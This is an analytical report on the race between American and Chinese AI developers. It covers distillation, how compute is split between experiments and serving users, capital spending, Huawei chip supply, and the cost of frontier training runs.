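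Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that methods like the first two have ended the advantage of scale. The methods are public, and Grogan says they let DeepSeek's R1 model match o1 for less than $6 million, about a thousandth of what the American industry had expected frontier training to cost. But that ratio compares the rental cost of one final run with a forecast of future budgets. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, only a tenfold difference, and the figure for o1 is a guess. American companies with far more chips can also use these methods.

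### Distillation from American models

Distillation also saves compute. In its original form, a student model learns from the probabilities that a stronger model, the teacher, assigns to all possible next tokens. The owner of a closed model doesn't normally reveal those probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the finished answers instead.

A little of this data goes a long way. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, to transfer R1's reasoning to smaller models from Alibaba. That is less than 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. The results depended on the student's size and on the skill:

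| Model | Active parameters (billions) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score in mathematics but less than half of its score in science. A narrow skill seems easier to transfer than broad knowledge, so savings measured on one benchmark can be misleading.

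Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" without closing it. If distillation cut the effective ratio from ten to three, the lag given by the simple formula, at a rate of 6 times a year, would fall from 15 months to about seven. Distillation could therefore explain much of the difference between the predicted and measured lags. Combining this saving with the 16- to 60-fold estimates would probably count it twice.

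Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 and plenty to improve a model's post-training. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its claims deserve some caution.

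DeepSeek has denied a similar accusation about OpenAI's models. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it said that it had not deliberately included their outputs when training V3's base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Such indirect copying is hard to avoid and makes stylistic evidence hard to interpret. One analysis of word choices suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much weight to give it. There are also rumours that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

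In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* says Kimi K3's weak cyber results support such allegations. Distillation would fit those results if Claude refused to help with hacking, since Moonshot would then have had few good answers to train on. But Moonshot may equally have concentrated on ordinary programming because customers pay for it.

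Distillation helps developers follow the leader more than it helps them overtake it. They have to wait until the leader's model is available, and the leader can restrict access to its best models. A model trained only on another model's finished answers also misses much of what it could learn through trial and error, so Chinese developers still need large reinforcement learning runs of their own.

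### Efficiency helps leaders too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has.

Suppose the leader can use 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run and the follower 10²⁵, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given model to a third in a year. The follower can now train a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was previously out of its reach. But the leader still has ten times as much compute, and can now train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

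On this view, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are what we should expect from a capable follower, and they don't show that compute has stopped mattering. The view also implies that new capabilities, including dangerous ones, will usually appear first at the companies with the most compute and then spread. The measured lags suggest that others have only a few months to prepare for the spread.

The argument is weaker where extra performance has little value. If a customer-service model is already good enough, the access effect still brings in new competitors, but the leader can't charge for the extra performance that the performance effect gives it. The argument also depends on leaders being able to adopt a follower's improvements. They usually can when the methods are published, but distillation is an exception because the leader has no stronger model to copy.

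RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim co-wrote, replies to critics of export controls who think scarcity forces Chinese companies to be more inventive. It argues that if having less compute led to better ideas, small start-ups would be ahead of the large laboratories. Scarcity may well encourage work on efficiency, but it also limits how many ideas a company can test.

DeepSeek says it needs more compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint, even though DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the controls. In its V3.2 report, the company said the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with fewer FLOP, and that it planned to use more pre-training compute in later versions. A company might exaggerate a chip shortage to win political support, but it has less reason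 to point out a weakness in its own product. DeepSeek's explanation is also plausible because broad knowledge is what the small distilled models lost most.

Tang Jie of Zhipu was gloomier, and said that the gap between Chinese and American AI might actually be widening.

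## Who can pay for and obtain a frontier programme

A few American companies could pay for a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's and get the chips for it, but no Chinese company could. ByteDance, the biggest Chinese spender, might raise much of the money, but Huawei would need almost two years to make enough chips, and ByteDance would have to buy every chip Huawei made in that time.

A frontier developer needs chips for more than the final training run. It has to run experiments first and serve customers afterwards, and both use chips that could otherwise go to training.

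### Experiments and reinforcement learning

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, and less than a tenth of that paid for the final runs of models it released. Epoch AI worked out the breakdown from press reports and its own estimates of the runs:

| What OpenAI's compute did in 2024 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion |
| Experiments, making training data, unreleased models | $4.5 billion |
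| Serving users | $1.8 billion |

GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $0.5 billion. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months.

These figures are rough. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. OpenAI also spreads its research computing costs over several years, and Epoch AI had to guess how much belonged to 2024. The serving figure leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

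Smaller companies show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute, about 23% of it on final runs. Zhipu spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final runs.

Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI, because followers can learn from others which ideas work and skip the failed experiments. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Zhipu doesn't. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though that figure is too low because the total still includes video research. The absolute amounts are better evidence that following is cheap, since each company stayed a few months behind the frontier while spending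 less than 5% of OpenAI's 2024 research budget.

Reinforcement learning is taking a growing share of training compute. In December 2026 MiniMax released M4, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. MiniMax says that M4's reinforcement learning used 20% as much compute as its pre-training. Two years earlier, all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 0.2% of the model's total training chip-hours.

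If MiniMax's 20% refers to FLOP, the share of chip time was probably higher. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning that adds 20% to pre-training FLOP would add 40% to chip time. MiniMax puts reinforcement learning and evaluation together at 30–40% of its research and development compute.

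### Serving users with the same chips

A chip can't be used to train a model while it is serving users. OpenAI used most of its compute for research and development in 2024, but by 2025 it divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025.

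MiniMax's M4 is the most striking recent case of a large model running well on Chinese chips. While a model writes a reply, it keeps a cache of intermediate data about every earlier token. The cache takes up high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once. MiniMax cut the cache per token to a quarter of its previous size and moved most of what remained to ordinary solid-state drives. At each layer, the model predicts which parts of the cache it will need two layers later, so the chip can load them in advance.

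Global Times, citing MiniMax's technical report, says one Ascend 950DT produced 1,589 tokens per second while each user received 100 per second. The chip therefore served about 16 users at once. MiniMax says this is three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300.

The 950DT has half the GB300's memory capacity and bandwidth but only 13% of its peak 4-bit speed, so it is at less of a disadvantage on work that depends on memory than on work that depends on 4-bit arithmetic. Training depends mostly on arithmetic, though usually at 8 or 16 bits. At 8 bits, the 950DT has about 22% of the B200's speed. These specifications suggest that the chip should be better at serving models than at training them.

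The throughput comparison is weaker evidence, because the two chips ran different models. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) points out that the comparison doesn't show Huawei's chip beating Nvidia's. M4 might run much faster on a GB300 than on Huawei's chip. MiniMax's figures also cover only serving, so they don't measure how well the 950DT performs in training.

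Tencent's experience is more direct evidence. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that models had become so efficient that Chinese chips could fully support serving them (Zheng 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). But he also said Tencent's next model might take longer because the new American rule had reduced the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies.

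Older Ascends seem to do much worse at serving. udn's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that servers with 910Bs or 910Cs produce between a sixth and a third as many tokens a day as H800 servers. In the training runs described earlier, the 910C delivered 40–75% of the useful FLOP/s that DeepSeek got from the H800. On these numbers, older Ascends fall further behind the H800 at serving than at training. The comparison is loose, since Goldman's range includes the slower 910B and daily output depends on how busy the servers are. Still, M4's result probably doesn't apply to Ascends in general, because MiniMax designed the model around scarce memory and ran it on a new chip.

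The 950DT is also scarce. If all 320,000 units that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 ran M4 at the reported speed, they would generate about 44 trillion tokens a day. Tencent's office assistant, WorkBuddy, alone uses more than 100 trillion a day, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. Many of those are probably input tokens, which take much less compute to process, but demand on this scale could easily use up the whole supply.

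Serving also brings in money immediately. MiniMax charges $3.10 per million output tokens, so a fully occupied 950DT would earn about $18 an hour. Using 10,000 of them for a 100-day training run instead would forgo up to $430 million in sales. No chip is fully occupied all the time, so the real loss would be smaller, but a company with little cash will still find it hard to turn customers away.

### What each side can spend

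*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion, the sum of their October forecasts. SemiAnalysis expects ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to spend about $100 billion combined.

The companies' own figures suggest that $100 billion is too low. ByteDance was considering spending as much as $70 billion, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026*. Tencent spent 166 billion yuan ($25 billion) in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). If its fourth quarter matches its third, it will spend about $37 billion for the year. Alibaba spent $7.6 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $30 billion a year. Together the three would spend about $137 billion, not counting Baidu, though ByteDance may spend less than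 it was considering.

The four American companies are therefore spending five to seven times as much as their Chinese counterparts. McGuire reported a sevenfold gap in late 2025 and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that it would widen to ninefold by 2027 while Chinese spending stayed flat. Chinese spending has instead roughly doubled in a year.

A Chinese company also gets less computing power for its money. Goldman estimates that Chinese chips require two to four times as much capital spending per unit of computing power as imported ones. A fivefold to sevenfold gap in spending could therefore mean a 10- to 28-fold gap in computing power, if Chinese companies bought only Chinese chips and spent the same share of their budgets on chips.

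Companies in both China and the United States are now spending more cash than they take in. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports third-quarter free cash flow (cash from the business minus capital spending) of minus 69 billion yuan at Tencent and minus 34.5 billion yuan at Alibaba. Amazon's was minus $33.5 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. ByteDance seems to have room to borrow more. It asked banks for $20 billion, was offered over $30 billion, and took $29.6 billion at a low interest rate.

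Specialised Chinese developers have much less:

- DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, when it raised about $7.4 billion, as reported by Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. It then raised another $15 billion in the autumn, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.
- Investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion in its latest funding round, and it plans to list its shares in early 2027.
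- MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By November their shares had fallen to about a tenth of their highs, although MiniMax's jumped by as much as 48% the day after it released M4.

By comparison, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026. Anthropic's prospectus lists $518 billion in future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations, according to Nairametrics' *DeepSeek nears $12 billion funding as investors bet big on AI* (2026).

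In 2024, Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but the bans on advanced chips. This was believable for a company that could train V3 for about $5.6 million. But analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To Raise Over $12 Billion In Tencent-Backed Funding*, think rising costs have since forced Liang to seek outside capital. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) describes computing power as the central priority of the autumn round, so the need for money is hard to separate from the need for chips.

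### The largest clusters

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best chips at a site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. This may be one of the largest known clusters of Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. By comparison, Meituan reported using 50,000 Chinese chips for LongCat-2.0.

DeepSeek's cluster will have the 16-bit speed of about 120,000 H100s if the company buys 910Cs, or about 80,000 if it buys 950DTs. That is 5–8% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, the largest American site. At 35% utilisation, the cluster could still complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five to seven months. A 910C cluster would cost about $8 billion, which DeepSeek can now afford. This estimate doubles the chips' list price to cover servers and networks.

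Power doesn't seem to be the main limit. Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım* puts DeepSeek's site in Ulanqab at around one gigawatt, enough for more than 600,000 910Cs. It also reports that ByteDance wants five to six gigawatts in the same city by early 2028, costing up to 960 billion yuan ($144 billion). Five gigawatts could power over three million 910Cs, twice as many chips as Huawei will make across its whole Ascend line in 2026. Ulanqab attracts these projects because it has cheap renewable power and cold weather, which lowers cooling costs.

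Goldman found in July 2026 that Chinese customers were moving into new data centers more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were scarce. The empty space can be useful later, but for now China finds it easier to build data centers than to fill them.

### Two training runs, priced and counted

A training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Grok 4's total, takes about 735,000 B200s or 2.2 million 910Cs running for 100 days at 35% utilisation. The table compares this with a run of Grok 4's size.

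| | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on B200s | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 910Cs | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on B200s | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 74,000 | 220,000 | 735,000 | 2.2 million |
| Price of the cluster | $5 billion | $11 billion | $51 billion | $114 billion |
| Share charged to the run, plus electricity | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| Power | 0.15 GW | 0.3 GW | 1.5 GW | 3.1 GW |
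| Share of the maker's 2026 output, by computing power | 0.7% | 19% | 7% | 190% |

The prices are double the list prices used earlier, to cover servers and networks. The shares of output are based on Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia and Huawei. If the 910Cs reached only 25% utilisation, the larger run would need 3.1 million of them.

The next table compares the price of each cluster with what the likely buyers can spend, assuming American companies buy B200s and Chinese companies buy 910Cs.

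| Buyer | Money in 2026 | Cluster for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Cluster for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2% | 23% |
| Alphabet | about $200 billion | 3% | 26% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 3% | 30% |
| Meta | about $140 billion | 4% | 37% |
| ByteDance | up to $70 billion | 16% | 163% |
| Tencent | about $37 billion | 31% | 310% |
| Alibaba | about $30 billion | 38% | 380% |
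| DeepSeek | about $22 billion | 52% | 520% |

DeepSeek's figure is the money it raised in 2026, and the others are capital spending.

For the larger run, chip supply limits a Chinese developer before money does. ByteDance's $70 billion would buy about 1.35 million 910Cs with their servers, three times as many as Huawei will make in 2026. Similarly, Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips is about $12 billion, a small fraction of what the large Chinese companies are spending.

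The Chinese government could pay the whole $114 billion and, unlike any company, could make other buyers wait. But it would still need all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in almost two years, leaving hardly any for serving models. Subsidised power would make little difference, since halving the electricity price would save about $300 million, or 0.3% of the cluster's cost.

Neither money nor chip production rules out the larger run in the United States. The harder problem is getting enough chips in one place and reserving them for the run. It would occupy all of Colossus 2 for about 111 days. It would have taken almost all of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.7 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending to about $50 billion in 2026. If its computing power tripled too, the run would need about a third of it. At the rental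 prices used earlier, the chip time would cost roughly $6 billion.

Leading labs could also scale up their training runs quickly if they chose to. Epoch AI notes that companies kept building data centers while growth in the size of training runs slowed, so they now have more compute relative to the size of each run.

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could each afford the cluster for the smaller run, and DeepSeek could buy it with about half the money it raised in 2026. But the cluster would take about half of Huawei's 910Cs for the year, so a buyer would have to outbid other companies or win official support. For MiniMax and Zhipu, the first obstacle would be money. Even the run's own share of the cost, about $0.8 billion, is roughly four to six times what each spent on research and development compute in a year.

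### Who can lead, follow or adapt

Five American labs had enough compute at the end of 2025 to attempt a frontier model: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Epoch AI's median estimates range from 615,000 H100 equivalents at xAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI. The group could shrink if the necessary spending keeps rising. SpaceX plans $278 billion of capital spending in 2027, more than the large Chinese internet companies combined will spend in 2026.

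A second group of companies can stay within a year of the frontier. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have done so repeatedly. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* gives MiniMax's M4 a score of 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro. MiniMax says the model is well behind the best foreign ones. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also in this group, and have the money to join the first group if they can get chips. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence expects American models to widen their lead in 2027, so some of these companies may struggle to stay within a year.

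Countries other than the United States and China could join the second group if they can buy American chips. Unemployment Labs estimated that the recent leading Chinese models each needed 500 to 3,000 Blackwells. A cluster of 3,000 B200s would cost about $210 million, including servers and networks, and many governments could pay that. Research and experiments would take several times as much compute as the final training run, and a new developer would also have to hire people who know how to train such models.

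Judging by the reported figures, the United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. McGuire says the United States planned to sell it 35,000 GB300s in 2025. If each has the B200's 16-bit speed, they could do about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, half of Grok 4's training compute and over 70 times DeepSeek-V3's. That would be enough to follow the frontier closely if one developer could use all of it.

Most universities, smaller companies and governments can only adapt models that others publish. This can still be worthwhile, as the Shenzhen team's work on DeepSeek's V4-Pro showed. But these users depend on what the followers choose to release. MiniMax, for example, plans to publish the parameters of a version of M4 with reduced hacking abilities and give the stronger version only to approved security researchers.

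### Will rising costs leave only a few developers?

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and warned that only the best-funded organisations would be able to keep up. The main counterargument is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability is falling. Reviewing its 2025 research, Epoch AI says that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, and that a company can't keep a lasting advantage with an unchanged model.

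Both trends can continue at once. The table starts from Grok 4's $500 million. The last column assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third each year, and that chips offer 1.49 times as much computing power per dollar.

| Mid-year | Most expensive run | Run as capable as Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $500 million | $500 million |
| 2026 | $1.2 billion | $110 million |
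| 2027 | $2.9 billion | $25 million |
| 2028 | $7 billion | $6 million |

If a developer limited to Ascend chips, whose price-performance has improved by only about 15% a year, paid the same as everyone else in 2025, it would pay about $12 million in 2028 instead of $6 million. That is still cheap, but the most expensive run would by then cost more than 500 times as much.

The concentration argument therefore holds only at the frontier, because the reply is right about everything behind it. Followers' survival depends on customers paying for a model that isn't the best, which they clearly will if the price is low enough. Lea calculates that M4's output tokens cost 69% less than those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

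But low entry costs attract many competitors. M4's output tokens cost 31% less than those of Alibaba's Qwen4 Max and 26% less than those of Zhipu's GLM-5.4. When DeepSeek released its inexpensive V4.1 Flash in September 2026, the shares of both MiniMax and Zhipu fell. On a widely shared chart, rivals that are neither better nor cheaper than DeepSeek fall in an area labelled the "DeepSeek death zone". A company that can afford to train a good model may still not earn enough to train the next one, which may be much larger. An analyst cited by Global Times expects most leading Chinese models to have 5 to 8 trillion parameters in 2027.

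The leaders depend on investors too. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within days of its stock market debut. If investors became less willing to pay for data centres, the most expensive runs would grow more slowly and followers could keep up more easily.

In China, chip supply may do more than cost to limit frontier training to a few companies. Measured by computing power, Huawei's entire 2026 output would equip about five clusters that could each complete a Grok 4-sized run in 100 days, with no chips left for serving models to users. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would take a large part of that supply, leaving less for Zhipu, MiniMax and any newcomer.
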